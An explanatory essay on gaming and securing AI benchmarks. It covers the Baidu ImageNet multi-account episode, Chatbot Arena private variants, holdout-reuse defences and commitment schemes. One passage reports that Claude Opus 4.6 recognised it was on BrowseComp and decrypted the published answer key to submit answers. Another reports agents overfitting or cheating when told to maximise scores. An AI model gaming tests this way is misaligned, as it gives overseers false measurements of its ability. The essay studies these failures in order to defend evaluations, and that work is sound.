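ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The organisers of its annual recognition contest kept the test labels secret and let each team submit to their server twice a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November and mid-May. The limit would have allowed fewer than 50 submissions. The organisers also reported that the team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March (ImageNet, 2015).

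Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%. Netimperative, a trade news site, compared this with 4.8% and 4.94% for Baidu's closest rivals. The organisers said the extra submissions could have let the team pick the luckiest of many similar systems and choose research directions based on the test data.

The test set had 100,000 images, so at this error rate the standard deviation of a score is about 0.07 points. By a rough calculation, luck alone would make the best of 200 equally good systems look about 0.18 points too good if their errors were independent. The effect was probably much smaller in practice, since near-identical systems make near-identical mistakes. Baidu's lead was about 0.2 points, so luck could account for most of it only if the errors were close to independent. The benefit of using test scores to guide research is harder to estimate.

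The organisers said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the Baidu team to stay away for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for a "mistake". Baidu then dismissed him, as Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Wu later told a reporter that the team had broken no rules and the allegation of cheating was baseless, according to AIwire (2015).

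### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and the larger the gap between two models' ratings, the more often the higher-rated one wins. The prompts keep changing, so the Arena is not a fixed evaluation set, but trainers can still use its scores to choose between versions of a model.

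Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected Arena votes between January and March 2025 and found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, tested shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The count for Meta rises to 43 with those on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Trainers did not have to publish the scores of variants that they dropped. (The Llama 4 version on the leaderboard also differed from the one that Meta released, which is a separate problem.)

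To show what a trainer can gain from this, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI company Cohere, submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated testing many variants and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in their main text.

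Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this. It said that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. In Arena's own simulation, the inflation was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. Arena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, and that any trainer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. But it promised to state this permission explicitly in a future version of the policy, which suggests that the existing text was unclear. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories.

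The two sides disagree less about statistics than they seem to. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so a gap of 17 points is within ordinary luck. But a trainer who picks the best variant benefits from that luck. At that precision, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. More votes per variant would lower that figure, so Arena's 11 points is plausible. Much of the larger simulated gain comes from real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that these differences are not a problem, because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help trainers find their best model.

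That defence is reasonable if the variant that wins the most votes is also the best model for other purposes, but Arena votes cannot show whether it is. The programmer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first public reply had not addressed the cherry-picking, which rewards trainers for gaming the system and hides how their other models performed.

Arena's best argument is that new votes keep arriving, so early luck affects a model's score less over time. It promised that if a trainer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. A fixed evaluation set has no such correction, so a model that got lucky on the set's 500 questions will get the same score every time anyone repeats the test.

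### Limiting what each score reveals

Submission limits are the simplest remedy. By the square-root formula, a trainer with 10 submissions to a 1,000-question test can gain about 3 points by majority voting, compared with 10 points for 100. The limit works only if the evaluator can tell who is submitting. The Baidu team exceeded one by using 30 accounts. Singh and colleagues recommend a public cap on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score, which would also let a verifier see how many models the trainer tried.

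Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, limits submissions and splits its secret test data into two parts. One part determines the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other determines the winners. Overfitting to the leaderboard therefore doesn't help anyone win, although the leaderboard may mislead people until the contest ends. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) likewise recommends judging contestants only on examples for which no score was ever reported. However, each such set can be used only once, so a benchmark that runs for years would need a steady supply of them.

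Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the trainer's previous best by a set margin. For example, if the margin is 1 point and the previous best is 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% leaves the leaderboard at 70%. If it scores 71.4%, the leaderboard shows 71%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin. The majority-vote attack therefore gets little information. Of 100 random sheets, only about five would set a new record even without a margin, and the trainer learns almost nothing about the other 95.

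The proof works by counting the possible series of reports. Scores can rise by a full step only a limited number of times, so there are far fewer possible series than if the evaluator published every score. We can then list every model the trainer could end up submitting and apply the bound for many fixed models to the whole list. The resulting error is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows very slowly with the number of submissions $k$.

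This guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. For 100 submissions to a 1,000-question test, the theorem guarantees only that the reported score is within about 33 points of the true score, even with the best choice of margin. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that an error of 1 point would take a million examples, and notes that a trainer with unlimited accounts can still carry out the attack. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added random noise and improved the rate to $1/n^{0.4}$, which would reduce the million examples to roughly 100,000 if the constants were equal.

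In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the Ladder did much better than the theorem guarantees. Under the majority-vote attack, its reported score stayed within the range expected from luck. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest through the Ladder, the ranking hardly changed. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still works against the Ladder, in which the attacker builds a model one feature at a time and keeps whichever feature makes the published score jump.

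*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a different method, the reusable holdout. The trainer has a training set, and the evaluator keeps a secret holdout set from the same source.

1. The trainer submits a model, and the evaluator computes its score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the evaluator reports only the training score. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
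3. If they differ by more, the model has overfitted the training set. The evaluator reports the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

As long as the two scores agree, the trainer learns only that about the holdout set. When they disagree, the noise hides the influence of any single question. This is a form of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that replacing one item in a dataset would barely change the probability of any answer. The evaluator can then answer exponentially many queries in the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them draw on the budget.

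Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on pure noise. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random features and labels chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst picked 500 features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a model. An ordinary holdout set reported an accuracy of over 63%, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The reusable holdout prevented this overfitting, and it still let the analyst find a good model when the researchers added 20 features that did predict the label.

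This is harder to apply to a language model, because its training data are not a sample of exam questions from the same source as the test. The proof lets the trainer replace the training score with any other estimate, such as the model's score on practice questions. But if that estimate were usually off by more than the threshold, the budget would soon run out.

An evaluator can reveal even less by saying only whether a model beat the previous best. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI agents this one-bit feedback while they developed models for eight machine-learning tasks. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the final model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy at 95% confidence. With 500 examples,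 the margin is about 15 points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that modify themselves and reuse a benchmark to decide which changes to keep.

### Why years of reuse did little damage

Machine-learning researchers have mostly done without these protections, and the damage seems small. They had been tuning models on the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new ones for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

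Such a drop could mean that the models had overfitted the old test or that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues compared old and new models to find out. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if overfitting caused the drop, they should have lost more than earlier models, but they lost less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell 12.5 points, from 56.5% on the old ImageNet set to 44.0% on the new one, while the best model fell 10.7 points, from 82.9% to 72.2%. Overall, each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking barely changed. The researchers also recovered nearly the original ImageNet accuracies by keeping only the easiest new images.

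This comparison would miss any inflation that was the same for every model. Kaggle's contests provide a cleaner test, because the company splits its public and private test data at random, so neither set should be harder than the other. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that Roelofs and colleagues compared the two in more than a hundred contests and found little overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), whose authors work with such contests, calls these results deeply surprising.

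Tuning on a small dataset can still go wrong. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automatic searches for the best training settings and found that over-tuning did some harm in about 40% of them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls tuning on the test set common practice and points out that earlier studies had not isolated its effect when every model in a comparison is tuned that way.

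Blum and Hardt suggest that one reason for the good results is that researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the record are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. After one agent had developed a model, a second summarised the method in at most 32 tokens, and a third, given only the summary and the training data, mostly succeeded in reproducing the result. One language-model recipe could be reproduced from a 16-token summary but not from an 8-token one. Such short summaries cannot carry much information about individual test questions, so most of the improvement must be real.

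### Are language-model benchmarks as safe?

The reassuring studies mostly used large test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* puts the typical size at 10,000 or more examples. With test sets that large, if 27 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best one scores at most about 0.9 points too high. Many language-model benchmarks are far smaller. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, picking the best of 27 such models could add 6.5 points, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

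Language-model leaderboards also publish more detail. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a leaderboard with one overall score has one record to beat, but when it reports separate scores for ten tasks, many different models can be the best under some weighting of the tasks. Each of these models gives the trainer new feedback. In the worst case, the number of test questions needed for reliable scores grows exponentially with the number of tasks, until it reaches the order of $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ submissions.

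They demonstrated this with a version of the majority-vote attack on four language-model benchmarks. They took two existing models that made different mistakes and built thousands of "routers" that sent each question to one model or the other at random. They then combined the more successful routers by majority vote. In one setup, the leaderboard showed a router's task scores if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The final router then took first place on the reused questions in 95% of trials on average, compared with 48% when the leaderboard showed only new overall records. The final router never came first on the held-out questions.

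The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. No evaluator with a sensible limit would allow that many, but a trainer with a public benchmark can use software to score as many routers as they like. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem.

How AI agents use scores as feedback depends partly on their instructions. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting when agents could see only scores and had a neutral prompt. When the agents had the validation data itself and were told to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. In Prasad and colleagues' coin-flip task, judges classed 16.3% of runs as cheating, but those agents had the public answers as well as scores.

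Limits on submissions, the Ladder and the reusable holdout all require an evaluator who keeps the questions private and controls which scores the trainer sees. *CapBencher* notes that trainers can overfit even to a private benchmark by using the scores they receive as feedback. With a public benchmark, trainers score their own models, and nobody else can count how many they tried before reporting the best.

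## Commitments to test data and to answers

When an evaluator keeps a test private, the verifier has to trust the evaluator. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 secret questions right. An evaluator who wants to help the trainer can delete 25 of the questions it got wrong, which raises the score from 80% to 84%, and nobody outside will notice. A commitment is a short value that the evaluator publishes before the test to fix its contents. When the evaluator later releases the test, anyone can check it against that value and detect this kind of tampering.

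### Binding and hiding

In symbols, a commitment is

$$c = \mathrm{Com}(m; r),$$

where $m$ is the message (here, the file of questions and answers), $r$ is a random number, and $c$ is the value that the evaluator publishes. To open the commitment, the evaluator reveals $m$ and $r$, and anyone can recompute $c$.

The scheme is binding if nobody can feasibly find two different messages $m$ and $m'$, with random numbers $r$ and $r'$, such that $\mathrm{Com}(m; r) = \mathrm{Com}(m'; r')$. Otherwise the evaluator could publish one value and decide later which of two tests to reveal. The scheme is hiding if $c$ reveals nothing useful about $m$. More exactly, someone who has two files of the same length and sees a commitment to one of them can't guess which one it is noticeably better than chance.

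A cryptographic hash function is enough to build such a scheme. SHA-256, a common choice, converts a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. The evaluator draws 256 random bits for $r$, puts them in front of the file, and publishes the hash of the whole:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m).$$

Opening $c$ in two different ways would require a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. The best general method of finding one takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, far beyond any computer, so the scheme is binding. Hiding requires the further assumption that the hash function behaves like a random one. A reader must then search up to $2^{256}$ values of $r$ to test even a single guess about $m$.

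### Why every answer needs a secret salt

A salt is random data that is hashed together with a message. Without a salt, anyone who guesses the message can confirm the guess by hashing it. For example, if an evaluator publishes an unsalted hash of each answer to a multiple-choice test, a trainer can hash "A", "B", "C" and "D" and match the results to the published hashes. Those four hashes reveal every answer, because questions with the same answer have the same hash.

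Adding the question number to each answer would only raise the work to four guesses per question, or 2,000 for a test of 500 questions. A salt that the trainer can see doesn't help either, because the trainer can include it in each guess. The evaluator must therefore use a fresh random salt for every answer and keep it secret until opening the commitment.

Hashing the whole answer key as one file makes the key infeasible to guess, because 500 four-option questions have $4^{500}$ possible keys. But an unsalted hash still lets a trainer with a leaked copy confirm that the copy is genuine.

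### Opening one question out of 1,024

With a single hash of the whole file, the evaluator has to reveal all of the questions or none. A Merkle tree lets the evaluator reveal them one at a time. For a test of 1,024 questions, the evaluator hashes each question together with its answer and a separate salt, then hashes neighbouring hashes in pairs, which leaves 512. Repeating the pairing leaves 256, then 128, and after ten rounds a single hash, called the root. The evaluator publishes only the root.

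To open question 1, the evaluator reveals the question, its answer, its salt and ten other hashes. The first is the hash of question 2, the next covers questions 3 and 4, the next covers 5 to 8, and so on up to the last, which covers 513 to 1,024. The verifier hashes question 1, combines the result with each of the ten hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The ten hashes total 320 bytes. A test of a million questions would need 20 hashes. The unopened questions stay hidden because each has its own secret salt.

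This makes spot checks possible. If 10% of the answers in a test are wrong, a random sample of 30 questions has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The evaluator must not choose the sample, and should retire the opened questions afterwards.

An auditor can also inspect the whole test privately. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, requires the benchmark's owner to give the auditors and the trainers the same commitment, then prove that the evaluation used the committed questions. Otherwise, the owner could show the auditors a carefully made test but use a worse one in the evaluation.

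### Commit, test, reveal

A complete protocol has four steps.

1. The evaluator fixes the questions, answers and grading rules, publishes a commitment to them, and has an independent service record the date.
2. The trainer submits a model, ideally after committing to it as well.
3. The evaluator runs the test and publishes the score.
4. The evaluator reveals the questions, answers, rules and salts, along with the model's responses. Anyone can recompute the commitment and mark the responses again.

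The grading rules belong in the first step because an evaluator who set them later could accept a loosely worded answer from one model and reject it from another. Regrading the responses catches scoring errors, but it can't show that the responses came from the submitted model. The last step also makes the test unusable for later models, since they can be trained on it.

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians tried a variant of this in which only the answers were secret. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), they published ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but never posted them or mentioned them in talks. They put the answers online in encrypted form, invited everyone to try AI systems on the questions, and released the answers on 13 February, about a week later.

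Encrypting a text does not always commit its owner to that text. With a one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key as long as the text, the owner can later produce a false key that decrypts the same file to any other text of that length. An evaluator who posts encrypted answers can prevent this by also publishing a salted hash of the answers.

### What the hash and the date prove

A published commitment to a dataset proves that the questions and answers did not change after it was published. The proof depends on knowing the publication date, and *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that a hash does not contain a date. Several research teams hashed their study plans in October 2026, and their evidence for the timing varies in strength.

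*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) recorded the time of its hash only in the researchers' private repository, and acknowledges that no independent party confirmed it. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes at four points with OSF, a public registry that does its own timestamping. The timing of amendments made between those points still depends on private records.

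*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain, where no single institution can backdate them. Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes, and for three steps of the study, the block anchoring the plan arrived 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. The researchers' own logs are the only evidence that those three plans came before the results.

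A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date, but the file may be much older. An evaluator can take questions that have circulated for years, hash them today and get a valid commitment. The commitment therefore doesn't show who had already seen the questions. The First Proof mathematicians had tried their questions on commercial AI systems while choosing which to use. They turned off the option to share data for training, but noted that Google would still keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. A commitment also doesn't show that the test is any good, since a file of wrong answers can be hashed too.

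### Committing to twenty tests and opening one

Suppose an evaluator commits to twenty sets of 500 questions, tests a model on all of them, and opens only the set with the highest score. The opened commitment passes every check. If the model's true accuracy is 70%, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 74% on average, and higher if some sets are easier than others. An evaluator who favoured a competitor could instead open the set with the lowest score.

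A public log prevents this if verifiers accept only commitments that appear in it. Anyone can read the log, and the operator can only add to it. The operator keeps it as a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root, so anyone can check with a few hashes that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. A verifier who looks up the evaluator then finds twenty entries and can ask why nineteen of them are unopened.

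For this to work, each entry should include the hash and, in plain text, the evaluator's name, the name of the test and a date for opening it. The log's operator also needs to check identities, or the evaluator could spread the twenty sets over twenty names, as the Baidu team spread its ImageNet submissions over 30 accounts.

A verifier who knows the number of sets can correct for it, as they can when a trainer has tried many models. For the best of twenty random sets of 500 questions, the margin from Hoeffding's bound widens from 6.1 points to 8.2. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, requires this kind of accounting. Every audit that begins uses up part of an error budget fixed in advance, even if nobody finishes it. An evaluator who abandons an audit that is going badly and starts another therefore uses up more of the budget.

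The evaluator could also give up the choice by committing to all twenty sets and letting a later public lottery draw decide which one to use.

### Registering the claim in advance

An evaluator who has fixed the questions can still adjust the claim. A model that scores 83% passes if the pass mark is 80% and fails if it is 85%, and a report written after the test rarely proves which mark was chosen beforehand. Medical researchers deal with this problem by filing a study's plan before collecting the data, a practice called pre-registration. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adapts the practice to AI by asking evaluators to submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before they run the test and to explain every deviation in the final report.

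Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change their plans. For each external test in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of conflicting information in language models, the researchers hashed the system, the commands for its competitors, the data, the scoring program and their hypotheses before producing any output. They then found a flaw in how they had measured results on earlier tests. Less than a day after freezing the plan for the third test, they amended it, adding a new version of their system and keeping the old one with its original measures. They state that nobody had yet read that test's answers or scores, but the hashes can't confirm this.

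Disclosing every registered plan also lets readers count the attempts. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) asked models to reason under altered laws of physics. For two of its three imaginary worlds, the researchers locked a first version of the test, then locked a second with an extra paragraph in the prompt, and took their headline results from the second. They published both versions, so readers can take the earlier attempt into account.

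Pre-registration is much weaker evidence when the person registering can privately run the test first. A trainer with a public benchmark can run it, see a score of 83%, register a pass mark of 80%, and then run it again officially. The registration's timestamp would not reveal the first run. This trick fails if somebody else keeps the questions from the trainer until the trainer has registered.

Software can make registration almost effortless. A developer seeking funds on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, has built a tool called PRML that writes a claim into nine fields, hashes them, obtains a timestamp from an independent authority and can add the hash to a public log. The developer claims only that this proves the pass mark was set before the result, not that the result is correct. PRML can't yet link the registered claim to evidence from the test run. To show the need for the tool, the developer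 read 29 published case studies from a Singapore programme for testing AI systems, and could recover the rule for passing or failing in only three. The count comes from someone promoting a remedy, but the developer published the verdict on each case study.

Few evaluators seem to pre-register so far. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered the public documentation of 635 benchmarks, and the field for a link to a pre-registered plan was empty for every one. This may understate the practice, because the records came from existing catalogues and would omit any plans those catalogues did not link to.

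### An answer key that anyone can decrypt

Some public benchmarks encrypt their answers but also publish the decryption key. This keeps readable answers out of web crawls while still letting anyone grade a model. But anyone who looks for the answers can decrypt them, and an AI agent with web access can now do so too.

BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web. It has 1,266 tasks, and the key to its encrypted answers is in its public source code. In March 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had used that key. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* recounts that, after hundreds of ordinary searches had failed, the model suspected that the question came from a benchmark. It then worked out which one and decrypted the answers. It succeeded on two tasks, or about 0.16% of the test, confirming one decrypted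 answer with a normal search and submitting the other directly. It tried this on 16 more tasks but ran into technical obstacles. Anthropic did not regard this as a security problem, because it had placed no restrictions on how the model could search.

The effect on the score was small. Anthropic reports in a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for the model that an improved check flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways while working as a team of agents. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those tasks. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the model working as a single agent, the check flagged three answers. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

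The Decoder reports rates of 0.87% for the team and 0.24% for the single agent. These match the 11 and 3 flagged answers, so they cover unintended solutions of every kind, not just decryption. Most of the solutions that didn't involve decryption probably came from web pages that already showed the answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, where an agent's search finds a page containing both the test question and its answer. When Anthropic applied the same check to a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged nine single-agent answers, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, a slightly larger drop than Opus had.

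If BrowseComp had published salted commitments instead of encrypted answers, the model would have found nothing to decrypt, because the salts would not have been online. But outsiders could not have graded their own models until someone opened the commitments.

### Grading against hashed answers

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises evaluators that keeping the questions, the answers or both private reduces the risk of contamination. Withholding only the answers lets anyone inspect the questions and put them to a model, but people then need a way to mark the responses without being given the answer key.

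*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing a hash of each correct answer next to the question. A developer hashes the model's answer the same way and checks whether the two hashes match. Bricman designed this for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as bioterrorism, where publishing the answer key would be dangerous. The organiser never sees the answers either. Experts submit questions with hashed answers, then answer one another's questions, and the organiser keeps only the questions on which their hashes agree.

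Changing one character of an answer changes its hash completely, so each question needs a single answer with a standard spelling, such as the name of a chemical. The answer must also be hard to guess. The salt is the question itself, which has to be public because everyone who grades a model needs it. This salt stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashes for all the questions, but the attacker can still try every plausible answer to each question, which takes at most two tries if the answer is yes or no.

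Bricman's defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, a single hash takes about a minute on one processor core, which is tolerable for someone marking a few hundred responses. An attacker with a list of 10,000 possible answers would need about a week per question on one core but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores, so slow hashing deters an amateur more than a company with a data centre.

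A model can shorten the list. As Bricman notes, a model that usually gets a question wrong may still produce the right answer somewhere in 100 attempts, and the hash then shows which attempt was right. In effect, the trainer gets unlimited feedback on individual questions, which is far more informative than an overall score. The scheme also doesn't stop trainers from falsely reporting a perfect result or, on a test of dangerous knowledge, a reassuringly poor one.

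### Proving that an answer is right

In *P4Bench*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues address part of the reporting problem. They publish the test problems, and a trainer whose model solves one submits a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation on secret data gave the stated result without revealing the data. Anyone can check that the submitted answer is correct without seeing it, so later models can't learn it from the web.

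They built the benchmark from two kinds of problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is Boolean satisfiability, which means finding true or false values that make a long logical formula true. The other is the discrete logarithm. A small example is finding $x$ such that $3^x$ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, since $3^4 = 81 = 4 \times 17 + 13$. Checking this takes one calculation, but finding $x$ takes a search that becomes very long for large numbers. The evaluator can check answers to both kinds with a formula, so neither needs an answer key. Most exam questions have no such formula, so the method would not work for history or medicine.

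A proof that an answer is correct does not show that the model found it. A trainer could get the answer from an ordinary program for solving logical formulas and credit it to the model. Proving that the model produced the answer is much more demanding.

### Capping the honest score

In *CapBencher*, the evaluator rewrites each question so that it has several correct answers and publishes just one of them, chosen at random. For example, "What is 17 × 24?" could become "Work out 17 × 24, then add either 0 or 1, as you like." Both 408 and 409 are then correct, and the evaluator flips a coin to decide which to publish. A model that can do the arithmetic still can't know how the coin fell, so even a perfect model should score about 50% on questions like this. *CapBencher* treats a score clearly above this cap as a sign that the model has learned the published answers.

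Suppose a model scores 62% on 200 such questions. The standard deviation of a perfect model's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

so the result lies $0.12/0.035 \approx 3.4$ standard deviations above the cap. A perfect model would do this well by luck less than once in 2,000 tests.

*How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark* presented an earlier version of this idea as a test for contamination. The test also catches trainers who use scores as feedback, because they end up fitting the coin flips. A trainer who used the majority-vote attack to reach 60% on 1,000 capped questions would score more than six standard deviations above the cap.

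The alarm is much less sensitive for weak models. If a model can solve a fraction $a$ of the questions and has memorised the published answers to a fraction $f$, its expected score is

$$f + (1-f)\frac{a}{2}.$$

A model that can solve 40% of the questions should score 20%. If it has memorised 35% of the answers, it scores 48%, which is more than twice as high but still below the cap. A trainer who knows about the cap can deliberately keep the score under it.

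The coin flips also make honestly trained models harder to compare, because they add noise and halve the gaps between scores. Two models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% would score about 40% and 35%. If their errors are independent, a ten-point gap exceeds the 95% margin of error after about 140 ordinary questions, but the halved gap needs about 720 capped questions. The ranking stays the same on average, but the test has to be about five times as long to show it equally clearly.

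### Trainers can solve public questions themselves

Hashmarks, P4Bench and CapBencher do not stop a trainer from solving the public questions with hired experts, a stronger model or a long computer search, and then training the model on the solutions. This is contamination even though nobody leaked an answer. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the research mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as several hundred problems that each take specialists hours to days. Most of the problems are private, but if 300 had been published and each took an expert two days, solving them would take 600 working days, or about a year for three experts. A large AI company could easily afford that.

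None of the three safeguards detects this. Hashed answers even help the trainer, who can use them to confirm each solution before training on it. In P4Bench, the model would recall correct solutions, so the proofs would be valid. With CapBencher, the trainer would teach the model that 17 × 24 is 408 and that either 408 or 409 is acceptable. The model would then score about 50%, the same as an uncontaminated model that can do the calculation, and would not trigger the alarm.

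Closing the test soon after publishing the questions limits the damage. First Proof allowed about a week, and Abouzaid and colleagues accepted that they could not reuse the questions. But a week is long enough for a mathematician to help an AI system, and nobody checked whether the systems had worked alone.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes the opposite, publishing the answers and hiding the questions. A language model converts the text of a question into large arrays of numbers and generates its answer from them. The evaluator would release those arrays instead of the text. Other developers would translate the arrays into their own model's internal format and run the model on them, without seeing the text. The answers could stay public because they are of little use without the questions.

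The proposal works only if nobody can easily recover the text, which looks hard to guarantee. A model that can answer a question from the arrays might also be able to repeat the question when asked. Translation between models is another obstacle, because a poor translation would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The First Proof organisers chose a simpler remedy for their second batch of ten problems. They ran four AI systems themselves on rented cloud computers between 28 May and 1 June, then published the problems and solutions on 10 June (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*).

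## Who is bound first, and who keeps the questions

The order of events protected First Proof's second batch, and it matters just as much in tests that use cryptographic commitments. A dataset commitment binds the evaluator to a set of questions, and a weight hash binds the trainer to a model. The hash is a short fingerprint of the model's parameters that changes if any parameter changes.

Whoever commits second can still react to the other. If the evaluator commits first, the trainer can train on the questions if they leak, which is more likely when a secret test stays in use for years. If the trainer commits first, the evaluator can write questions that the model is likely to get right or wrong.

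| Arrangement | Are the questions unseen? | Is the score kept from being feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Public data, later model | No | No, trainers can run the test themselves |
| Secret committed data, later model | Only if the custodian keeps the secret | Only if the custodian limits which scores trainers see |
| Fixed model, then a random draw from a committed pool | Only the questions that never leaked | Yes for this draw, but earlier draws may have helped |
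| Fixed model, then newly written questions | Yes, if the material is really new | Yes |

The custodian is the party that keeps a secret test set secret, usually the evaluator.

None of these arrangements secures the other three conditions. A truthful score requires an honest tester, or a proof that the fixed model earned it. Public questions are the easiest to check for mistakes because anyone can read them, while questions written in a hurry after a deadline are probably the hardest. A buyer can compare the product with a weight hash only if they have access to the product's weights.

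An evaluator who writes questions after seeing the model can give up most of their freedom to choose them by announcing a selection rule in advance. For example, the test could consist of every bug report that 100 named software projects resolve in the next three months. Nobody knows those questions when the rule is announced, and the evaluator can't choose them.

### Drawing questions at random from a committed pool

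Writing new questions for every model is expensive, so an evaluator might write a large pool once and draw each test from it. Suppose the pool has 5,000 questions and each test uses 500.

1. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the pool, in the form of a Merkle root.
2. The trainer publishes a weight hash.
3. On a date that both agreed beforehand, a public lottery produces a random number, and a published program turns it into a list of 500 question numbers.
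4. The evaluator tests the model on those questions and opens them, so anyone can check that they came from the pool and match the list.

The lottery has to come after the trainer has fixed the model and the evaluator has fixed the pool. A trainer who knew in advance which 500 questions would be drawn could train on just those, and an evaluator who knew could put easy questions in the chosen positions.

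Now suppose the trainer has got hold of 500 questions from the pool, or 10%, and the model has memorised the answers. On other questions, it is right 60% of the time. If a fraction $f$ of the pool has leaked and the model's real accuracy is $a$, the expected score is

$$f + (1-f)a = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.64.$$

The model scores about 64% even if the lottery is fair. A typical draw includes about 50 memorised questions, and 95% of draws include between 38 and 62, which changes the expected score by only about a point either way. A verifier would see nothing wrong with 64%. Even to compare the model's score with its score on freshly written questions, the verifier would need about 1,100 questions of each kind before a four-point gap exceeded the 95% margin of error.

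The draw does stop the trainer from targeting the test. Memorising the 500 test questions in advance would have raised the score from 60% to 100%, whereas memorising 500 arbitrary questions from the pool raises it by four points. A pool of 50,000 would cut the gain to 0.4 points. But a leak often includes the whole file, and a trainer with a copy of the entire pool scores 100% however large the pool is.

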